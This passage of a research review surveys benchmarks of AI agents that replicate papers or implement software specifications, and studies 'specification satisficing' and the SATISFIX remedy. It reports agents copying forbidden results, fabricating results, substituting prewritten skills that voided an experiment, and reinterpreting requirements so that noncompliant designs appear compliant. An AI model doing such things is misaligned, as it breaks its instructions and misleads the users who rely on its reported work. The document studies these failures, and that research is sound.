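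evidence ≈ −½ N ln(RSS/N) − ½ M ln N

Here N is the number of data points, M is the number of model parameters, and RSS is the sum of squared errors. The agent named the function "evidence_bic", after the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation with this form. The evidence it computed rose steeply and then fell slowly as the models became more complex, which is roughly the right shape, but the peak was in the wrong place.

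The paper's author commented that the task description gave no advice on calculating the evidence, but that the paper gives the full equation. A grader who had read only the task description would have called the agent's choice gap-filling. The function's name suggests that the agent knew it was using a standard approximation, but doesn't show whether it had noticed the paper's equation.

### How the authors rated the runs

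Ten authors rated runs by three of the models on their own papers. A higher score for cheating means less cheating:

| Model | Understood the intent (1–5) | Quality of execution (1–5) | Absence of cheating (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.26 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.03 | 3.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.08 | 2.81 | 3.51 |

An intent rating of 4 means a full grasp of the task, including its data and constraints, and an execution rating of 3 means the solution basically works but has minor errors. The authors therefore thought Claude usually interpreted the paper's requirements correctly but implemented them less well. The other two models had much smaller differences between the two ratings, and their problems started with interpreting the task.

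These ratings are only a rough guide. There were ten raters, and those with several papers rated only the highest-scoring one, which probably raises the ratings a little. The two five-point scales also overlap, since an agent that replaces a stated method could lose marks for ignoring a constraint or for a flawed implementation.

On the cheating scale, 4 means no sign of cheating and 3 means minor concerns, such as an unexplained number. An experiment with the unmasked papers gives clearer evidence of cheating. The instructions still forbade agents to copy results from the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, largely because it copied them. The scores of GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models didn't rise. Each model had only one run in this experiment, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain is too large to be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the authors rated best at understanding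 a task, was also the most inclined to break this rule.

### Comparing agents with human replicators

Social scientists often distinguish reproduction, which repeats an analysis on the original data, from replication, which tests the same claim on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents on replication, using 39 published claims from fields such as economics, psychology and sociology. Human researchers had already tested each claim as part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and found that 20 held up and 19 did not.

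Each human team had published a preregistration, a plan written before the analysis that says what the team will do and what will count as success. Afterwards it wrote a report. An agent goes through similar stages:

1. **Extraction.** It reads the original paper, fills in a form about the claim, data, method and results, and searches the web for new data.
2. **Generation.** It writes its own preregistration and runs the analysis. The benchmark supplies the new data at this point, so a failed search doesn't spoil the rest.
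3. **Interpretation.** It compares its results with the original ones and decides whether the claim held up.

GPT-5 was weakest at finding data. In the 19 studies where the data were online, it found at least one of the required sources 63% of the time and all of them 16% of the time. It did much better at running the analysis, scoring 95 out of 100. Its final verdict matched the human team's in 30 of the 39 studies, compared with 26 for o3, 24 for GPT-4o, 19 for GPT-5-mini and 20 for an agent that always answered "held up".

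The human records let a grader check an agent's plan as well as its conclusion, but they include choices the human team made where the paper gave no details. Suppose the original paper says only that its analysis "controls for income". The human team might sort people into income bands, while the agent uses the logarithm of income. Both choices are consistent with the paper, but a grader comparing the two plans could mark the agent down. A low score for a plan therefore shows that it differs from one human team's plan, but not necessarily that it departs from the paper.

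The scores also depend heavily on the grading model. GPT-5's plans scored 79 out of 100 with GPT-4o as the judge and 54 with GPT-5 as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o for their main results because it agreed better with human graders.

In one run, the agent departed more definitely from its specification, which was to translate an analysis script from R into Python. The R script, which the agent had read, loads `data_clean_5pct.rds`. The agent's first translation loaded no data and crashed, so the agent added a line that loaded `data_clean.rds`, a different file in the same folder. The program then ran normally and led to the wrong conclusion about the claim. According to its notes, the agent was fixing a crash and never compared the two files, so this looks like a slip rather than improvisation.

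Nobody has counted how often such departures happened. Nguyen and colleagues report between 11 and 74 "implementation errors" per model, which include carrying out the wrong procedure. But they found these errors by searching the logs for error messages, and loading the wrong file produced no error message.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the new data without the human team's code, so it had to work from written descriptions of the method. Its plans scored higher, partly because it spent more time exploring the data, but its conclusions agreed less with the human team's. They attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of writing working code while staying faithful to the original method. Another reason may be that the code contains the human team's answers to questions the paper leaves open, so an agent with the code would agree with that team more often.

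### Rewarding a faithful smaller experiment

Even a paper that gives every detail may describe an experiment too large for the time available. In Replica, a set of tasks by Falck and colleagues, an agent has an hour to recreate a missing figure. If the full experiment would take longer, the agent is allowed to scale it down, for instance by using a smaller model or fewer repetitions. It has to explain the changes in a write-up, and it loses marks for simplifying an experiment it could have run in full in that time.

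These rules make departures easier to judge, because a grader can ask whether a cut was necessary, whether the agent disclosed it, and whether the smaller experiment still tests the same thing. One task concerns Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring Minecraft, and the missing figure tests whether those skills help with new tasks. A shorter learning phase would be a legitimate cut, but in its best run Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a library of prewritten skills, including some that solved the target tasks, so the run never tested whether learned skills transfer.

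Falck and colleagues used the judge's scores to train an agent called Faraday, a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's Codex to write the code. On the Voyager task, Faraday ran a real learning phase. In another task, Codex couldn't get a small neural network to learn a rhythm and began setting the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. But the examples above come from tasks that Falck and colleagues chose because Faraday had its largest leads there. The judge averages five scores, and only one measures whether the agent implemented what the paper describes. Faraday roughly matched Claude on that score, so its higher average doesn't clearly show that it follows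 a paper's method more closely. It gained more from running fuller experiments and supporting the paper's claims better.

The judge's reliability is also in some doubt. On ten tasks chosen because the judge disagreed with a simpler one, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The experts agreed little more with one another (0.30), so part of the problem is that specialists disagree about what makes a good replication.

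Better instructions didn't produce the same improvement. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompt for Codex 24 times, using the judge's comments on earlier runs. The final prompt warned against the specific failures in those runs, but it hardly raised the score.

### The same research in a fuller document

Liu and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed the document. They set 150 tasks, ten for each of 15 PaperBench papers, with 1,743 requirements in total. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task with equal budgets. One received the paper and its authors' code. The other received only an "Agent-Native Research Artifact", a structured folder of text files and code that records the same research by listing the paper's claims, the method, every setting with the reason for it, and the evidence for each result.

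A judge model that didn't know which agent had done the work marked each requirement as met, partly met or missed. Harder tasks counted for more:

| | Paper and code | Structured record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted success rate | 57.4% | 64.4% |
| Papers on which it did better | 2 | 8 |

The two agents tied on the other five papers. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.028) only in a test that accounts for the size of the differences. A test that counts only the eight wins and two losses gives a p-value of about 0.11. The record's advantage was 4.9 percentage points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones, which makes sense if hard tasks depend more on details that papers omit.

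Liu and colleagues compiled each record from the paper, the code and PaperBench's expert rubric, which contains details that the paper omits and was written to grade replications of these same papers. The agent with the record may have benefited from having more information, finding it more easily, or using a document focused on what the judge would check.

In at least one case, a paper whose method sorts rewards into 32 bins, the agent with the ordinary materials struggled mainly with software. It had trouble with the authors' code and completed only three training attempts before its budget ran out. The agent with the record rewrote the method in a different software framework and trained 17 models.

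At face value, the better document removed 7 of the 42.6 percentage points that the first agent lost, so roughly a sixth of the failure was due to the document. This estimate may be too low for an agent that has only the paper, because the authors' code already fills many of the paper's gaps, but it may also be too high because the record drew on the rubric.

The remaining 36 points are harder to blame on missing details. In a separate test of 115 questions about settings and other details needed for replication, agents with the record answered 93% correctly, and agents with the ordinary materials answered 68%. An agent with the record could find nearly all such details when asked, but it missed about a third of the weighted requirements when it had to carry out the replication. Some of that shortfall probably came from limited budgets and failed experiments, but the agent with the record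 also made up its results in one run. The agent with the ordinary materials did so in two.

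## Specification satisficing: agents that consider a compliant choice and reject it

In many of the cases so far, the finished work doesn't show whether the agent overlooked a requirement or set it aside. Wang and Zhang therefore looked at what agents conclude before they write any code. They found that an agent sometimes considers a design that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option.

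By their definition, an agent satisfices on a requirement when three things are true:

1. It considers a choice that meets the requirement.
2. It commits, in its reasoning or its code, to another choice that does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts that other choice, because the choice would meet the requirement if some assumption of the agent's own were true. The assumption doesn't follow from the task description.

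An agent that forgets or misreads a requirement fails the first condition. Satisficing is a form of improvisation, but the agent doesn't always weaken the requirement knowingly, because under the third condition it may believe it has complied.

### Two words in the cattrs task

The paper's worked example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects with typed fields. DeepSeek V4 Flash, running in mini-swe-agent, had to add "partial structuring". If some fields of the input can't be converted, the library should still convert the others and return a `PartialResult`, which records the converted ("structured") fields and the failed ones. A `refine` method then takes new data and returns a new `PartialResult`, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields".

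Suppose the input has three fields that should all be numbers. Field `a` is 1, but `b` and `c` contain words, so they fail. The user then calls `refine` with 2 for `b` and 9 for `a`. According to the requirement, `b` should become 2, `a` should stay 1, and `c` should still be a failed field. (The values are invented, but the fields follow the paper's example.) The agent reasoned as follows:

1. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. This meets the requirement, because `a` stays 1.
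2. It noticed a drawback. The user has supplied nothing new for `c`, and with this design `c` would lose its original error. The agent wanted to keep that error, although the task didn't ask for it.
3. It turned to a second design, which merges the new data into the whole original input. The error for `c` survives, but `a` becomes 9.
4. It saw the problem and reinterpreted the requirement. "Preserving structured fields", it wrote, would mean that "the existing structured fields remain in the result". Field `a` is still in the result, so the second design complies on this reading.
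5. It implemented the second design and failed two of the 69 tests. The task therefore counted as failed.

Preferring to keep the error for `c` was a harmless way to fill a gap in the specification. The agent's mistake was putting this preference above a written requirement when it could have satisfied both. In a later run, it did so by keeping the whole original input but applying new data only to the failed fields, and it passed all 69 tests.

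The agent's reading has some merit, since a user who supplies a new value for `a` may well want the program to use it. But the agent had already called its design "arguably not 'preserving'", so it recognised the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

### Four types of reason

Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason for accepting a choice that does not meet the specification. The cattrs case belongs to the first type. The examples here are invented and use the configuration-file parser that must stop with an error if a key appears twice. In each example, the agent has already considered a parser that meets this requirement.

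- **Intended reinterpretation.** The agent decides that the requirement can be read in another way. It takes "stop with an error" to mean that the parser may log an error and return the values it has read so far.
- **Narrowed scope.** The agent decides that some situations covered by the requirement won't arise. It assumes that other programs will generate all the files and never repeat a key, so it leaves out the check.
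- **Lowered standard.** The agent decides that a weaker version is good enough. It makes the parser detect repeated keys only when they are on neighbouring lines, because this catches the most likely mistakes.
- **Perceived conflict.** The agent decides that the requirement clashes with another one. The parser must also read files written for the previous version, so the agent allows repeated keys in case an old file contains them.

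Lowering the standard comes closest to knowingly weakening a requirement, because the agent can do it without believing that it has met the full requirement. A perceived conflict is the hardest type to judge because the two requirements may actually contradict each other. If they do, no program can satisfy both, and the specification is at fault.

### What the counts measure

Wang and Zhang counted such choices in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks from 91 existing repositories. Huang and colleagues released the benchmark in July 2026. Its specifications average about 300 words and its solutions about 700 lines of changes, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which compares several benchmarks.

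Just before the agent began to write code, Wang and Zhang asked it where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from what the task stated. They then classified its answers:

| Type of reason | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended reinterpretation | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | 13 | 23 |
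| All reported items | 90 | 227 |
| Tasks with at least one item | 61 of 113 | 105 of 113 |

The percentages, including the 93% of tasks for DeepSeek's model in the last row, are based on answers the agents gave before coding, in reply to a question that invited such answers. Wang and Zhang also counted items in which the agent was still undecided between a compliant choice and a noncompliant one. Nobody checked whether the final code violated each requirement, so these figures are not violation rates.

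Language models also did most of the labelling. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each labelled every task, and an author settled only their disagreements, so any mistake both models made is still in the table. Agreement between models on this sort of judgement can be low. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, two models labelling the same 275 failures agreed on 55% of them, though they had 17 labels to choose from.

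The reported items are also a poor predictor of which tasks an agent will fail. When it was not asked about its choices, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 47.1% of the 61 tasks with reported items and 40.9% of the other 52. If most of the items were real violations that the tests covered, Luna should have done worse on the 61. DeepSeek's model reported two and a half times as many items as Luna but solved more tasks. Many of the items were probably doubts that did not correspond to real violations, or choices that the tests accepted.

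The counts could also be too low, because Wang and Zhang asked only once per task and so missed any choice the agent made later, while coding.

### Independent counts of missed requirements

Other researchers have counted requirements that agents left out, half finished or got wrong, without checking whether the agent had considered a better choice.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, studied building from nothing. Their agents received only a requirements document for each of 50 recent Python projects, and a language model judged each requirement with the help of test results. The best combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one agent to write the code and another to test it, met 53.5% of the requirements. Zeng and colleagues then sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs. A model proposed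 a label for each one and people corrected it:

| What was wrong | Share of unmet requirements |
| --- | --- |
| The feature was absent | 32.4% |
| The feature was only partly there | 18.1% |
| The feature was there but behaved incorrectly | 34.1% |
| Something the feature depended on was missing or broken | 15.3% |

(The paper's text gives 21.7% for partly implemented features, but the shares only add up to 100% with the 18.1% in its table.)

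They classified the causes separately. The agent had overlooked 27.9% of the unmet requirements and had misunderstood or oversimplified another 22.2%. For 12.5%, it had handled the main case but ignored the edge cases. Only 3.2% were too technically difficult. No category covers compliant designs that the agent considered and rejected. An outside observer could mistake a deliberate reinterpretation for a misunderstanding, or a lowered standard for neglect of edge cases. If the labels are right, those two categories probably contain most of any satisficing, so it would account for at most about a third of the unmet requirements, and possibly far less.

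*Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on existing software projects. Each of its 634 tasks gives the agent a real change to a project's documentation, and the agent must write the code that makes the new text true. The project's own developers wrote the tests. People checked some of the tasks for clear documentation and accurate tests, and eliminated about half of those they checked. The best agent solved 37.7% of the 114 tasks that remained.

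Jiang and colleagues read the records of 160 failed attempts, ten for each combination of eight models and two harnesses:

| Problem | Share of failed attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Implemented the feature by changing the code of existing features | 39.4% |
| Misunderstood when the program should raise or suppress an error | 33.1% |
| Misunderstood an edge case, a threshold or a condition | 20.0% |
| Handled invalid input differently from the developers, where the documentation was silent | 7.9% |

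The last figure is probably a misprint for 7.5%. No whole number of attempts out of 160 rounds to 7.9%, but 12 attempts is 7.5% and makes the four groups add up to 160.

About half of the failures therefore involved something that the documentation stated. The documentation for one task from the astronomy library astropy described new options for choosing the columns on which to join two tables, and prohibited users from combining them with the older option. The agent built the new options but left out much of that restriction. In the final group, by contrast, the agents filled a gap in the documentation and failed tests as a result.

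Omissions also vary by model. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, unimplemented requirements accounted for 8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 21% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The overall share rose from 14% to 18% after a second model reran the failures that the first couldn't attribute to the agent. The second model also attributed 17% of all failures to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. The study adapted its labels from DeepSWE's classification of failures.

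In *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), requirements change over 5 to 15 rounds. Weaker agents typically missed requirements in the early rounds. Stronger agents lasted longer, but then broke working features or struggled with instructions that conflicted with earlier ones. Perceived conflicts may therefore matter more as agents improve, although in this benchmark a conflict often means that the user really has changed their mind.

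### From existing repositories to an empty folder

DeepSWE tasks are additions to existing software, so the results may not fully apply to agents that build a whole product. The cattrs case very probably does apply, because the `refine` method was new and nothing in the agent's published reasoning depended on the code around it. An agent writing the entire library from its documentation could have made the same choice for the same reason.

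The frequency is harder to generalize. A 300-word description leaves more room for interpretation than Zero2Repo's requirements documents and interface contracts. Existing code can also give an agent reasons to depart from a requirement, such as matching how the rest of the project behaves. But the specification for a whole product contains many more requirements that the agent could reinterpret.

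Decisions made during planning may also do more damage in a new project. Zeng and colleagues tried adding a third agent that wrote a design before the coding began. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requirements met fell from 53.5% to 32.8%. They suggest, but didn't directly test, that the coding agent followed the design even where it differed from the requirements document, although it had both. If so, one reinterpreted requirement in an early plan could affect everything built on it.

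*FeatureBench* (2026) tests agents on adding features to existing repositories and on building features from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands had an average pass rate of 46.2% on the first kind of task and 42.2% on the second. It solved 11.4% of the first kind and 5.9% of the second, but judging by the percentages, there were only 34 tasks of the second kind, so 5.9% is two tasks. Some weaker models had higher pass rates from scratch than in existing repositories. These results give no strong reason to expect very different behaviour in an empty folder, but because *FeatureBench* doesn't classify failures by requirement, they can't show whether satisficing is equally common there.

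### Self-review as a remedy

An obvious remedy for missed requirements is to have the agent check its own work. Wang and Zhang tested three existing methods on DeepSWE with GPT-5.6 Luna, along with their own method, SATISFIX. The figures are averages over four runs of all 113 tasks:

| Method | What the agent does | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | Works as usual | 44.25% | $0.64 |
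| DeCRIM | Lists the requirements and checks its output against each one | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its output over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| ProgCo | Writes a program to verify its output, then revises | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its departures from the requirements, then reconsiders them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

The three self-review methods gained at most two points. DeCRIM's result is the most surprising, because checking requirements one by one seems like a good way to catch missed ones. Wang and Zhang explain that an agent that satisfices has already accepted its choice. In the cattrs case, an agent working through a checklist would apply its own reading of "preserving structured fields" and mark the requirement as met.

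Models' attachment to their own reasoning is a plausible explanation, but reviewing code may simply be hard for them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, ten models judged finished implementations without knowing who had written them, and they were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Most of the code came from other models, so attachment can't be the whole problem.

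The agents' own tests helped just as little. Submissions that had just passed them failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An outside signal helped much more: five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their misses in one attempt when told only that verification had failed. However, giving that signal requires already knowing that the work is wrong.

The value of self-review also seems to depend on the model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing its own draft helped GPT-5.5 but added little for Claude Opus 4.7, possibly because Claude had already caught most of the errors that a reader could find. Review can also make a program worse. In one case, the reviewing model replaced a correct rule with one that failed the hidden tests.

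### Asking for advice instead of mistakes

SATISFIX steps in once, just before the agent writes code, and it avoids asking whether the agent has made a mistake.

First, the agent receives a message supposedly from the task's maintainers, who say they may revise the task description and ask where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. For each case, the agent reports the requirement, its own choice and its reason. The message treats the agent as an adviser helping to improve the description, which gives it a reason to report choices that a satisfied developer would have no reason to mention.

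The agent is then told that the description will not change and that its role is developer again. It must list alternatives to each choice it reported and plan how to check each one against the description, without making any decisions yet. A final message tells it to carry out the checks, decide whether to keep or change each choice, and complete the task.

In the cattrs case, the agent, acting as an adviser, reported that its design "violates a strict reading" of the requirement. It called the requirement ambiguous and its design the "simplest implementation", but simplicity doesn't appear as a motive in the earlier reasoning quoted in the paper. When the agent reread the description as a developer, it concluded that it shouldn't disturb the structured fields, and it changed the design.

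SATISFIX solved about seven more of the benchmark's 113 tasks than the ordinary agent, a gain of 6 percentage points. Results varied by about 3 points from run to run. With four runs of each method, this gain is unlikely to be chance, but the 4-point lead over Self-Refine is less certain. SATISFIX also raised the share of tasks solved from 53.3% to 57.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42.3% to 47.8% with Qwen3.8-27B. On the 51 hardest tasks of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, five models each solved two to six more tasks with SATISFIX.

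GPT-5.6 Luna's gain came mostly from the tasks where it had reported a questionable choice. In the first run, SATISFIX solved 55.7% of those 61 tasks, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary agent. On the other 52, the figures were 42.3% and 40.9%. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from reconsidering such choices and not just from an extra pause before coding.

Wang and Zhang also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

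| Version, one run each | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Full SATISFIX | 49.6% |
| Without the adviser role | 43.4% |
| Without the reconsideration step | 47.8% |
| A request to check the plan for mistakes, in place of both | 44.2% |
| Ordinary agent | 43.4% |

Most of the gain came from the adviser role. The agent did no better when asked the same question without the role than when asked nothing. Dropping the reconsideration step lowered the result by only two tasks, well within the variation between runs. Writing the choices down for someone else may have been enough to make the agent reconsider them.

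### A false message and long lists of doubts

The adviser role depends on a deception, because no maintainers sent the first message. In the next message, the user admits this, apologises and confirms that the task hasn't changed. Wang and Zhang didn't measure whether the deception affects how the agent treats later messages. An agent that knows its user has made one false claim might reasonably doubt a genuine change to the specification. They also didn't test openly asking the agent to act as an adviser, so nobody knows whether the deception is necessary.

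The method may also work badly when the agent has many choices to reconsider. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, comparing the first SATISFIX run with the average of four ordinary runs:

| Questionable choices reported | Tasks | Solved with SATISFIX | Solved by the ordinary agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 39 | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| Two | 29 | 65.5% | 47.4% |
| Three or more | 36 | 44.4% | 54.2% |

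Wang and Zhang suggest that an agent with many such choices has built its whole plan on them, so reopening them all at once helps less. The drop in the last row is three or four tasks in a single run and could be chance. It still matters when an agent builds a product from a long specification, because the agent could easily have dozens of doubts. Asking about one feature at a time might avoid the problem, but Wang and Zhang leave repeated questioning for future work.

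A project with real maintainers can ask them to settle unclear requirements before coding begins. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents rebuild ten Linux utilities, including grep and make, from their manuals. Before any coding, an agent listed every place where the manual was silent or ambiguous and suggested how to resolve it. A person made each decision, which was then added to the plan. The study measured how reliably the programs handled random input, so its results don't show whether the list reduced missed requirements. Such a list also wouldn't include a clear requirement that the agent had decided to weaken. But the agent in the cattrs case called "preserving structured fields" ambiguous once someone asked, and a maintainer could have settled that question in one sentence.
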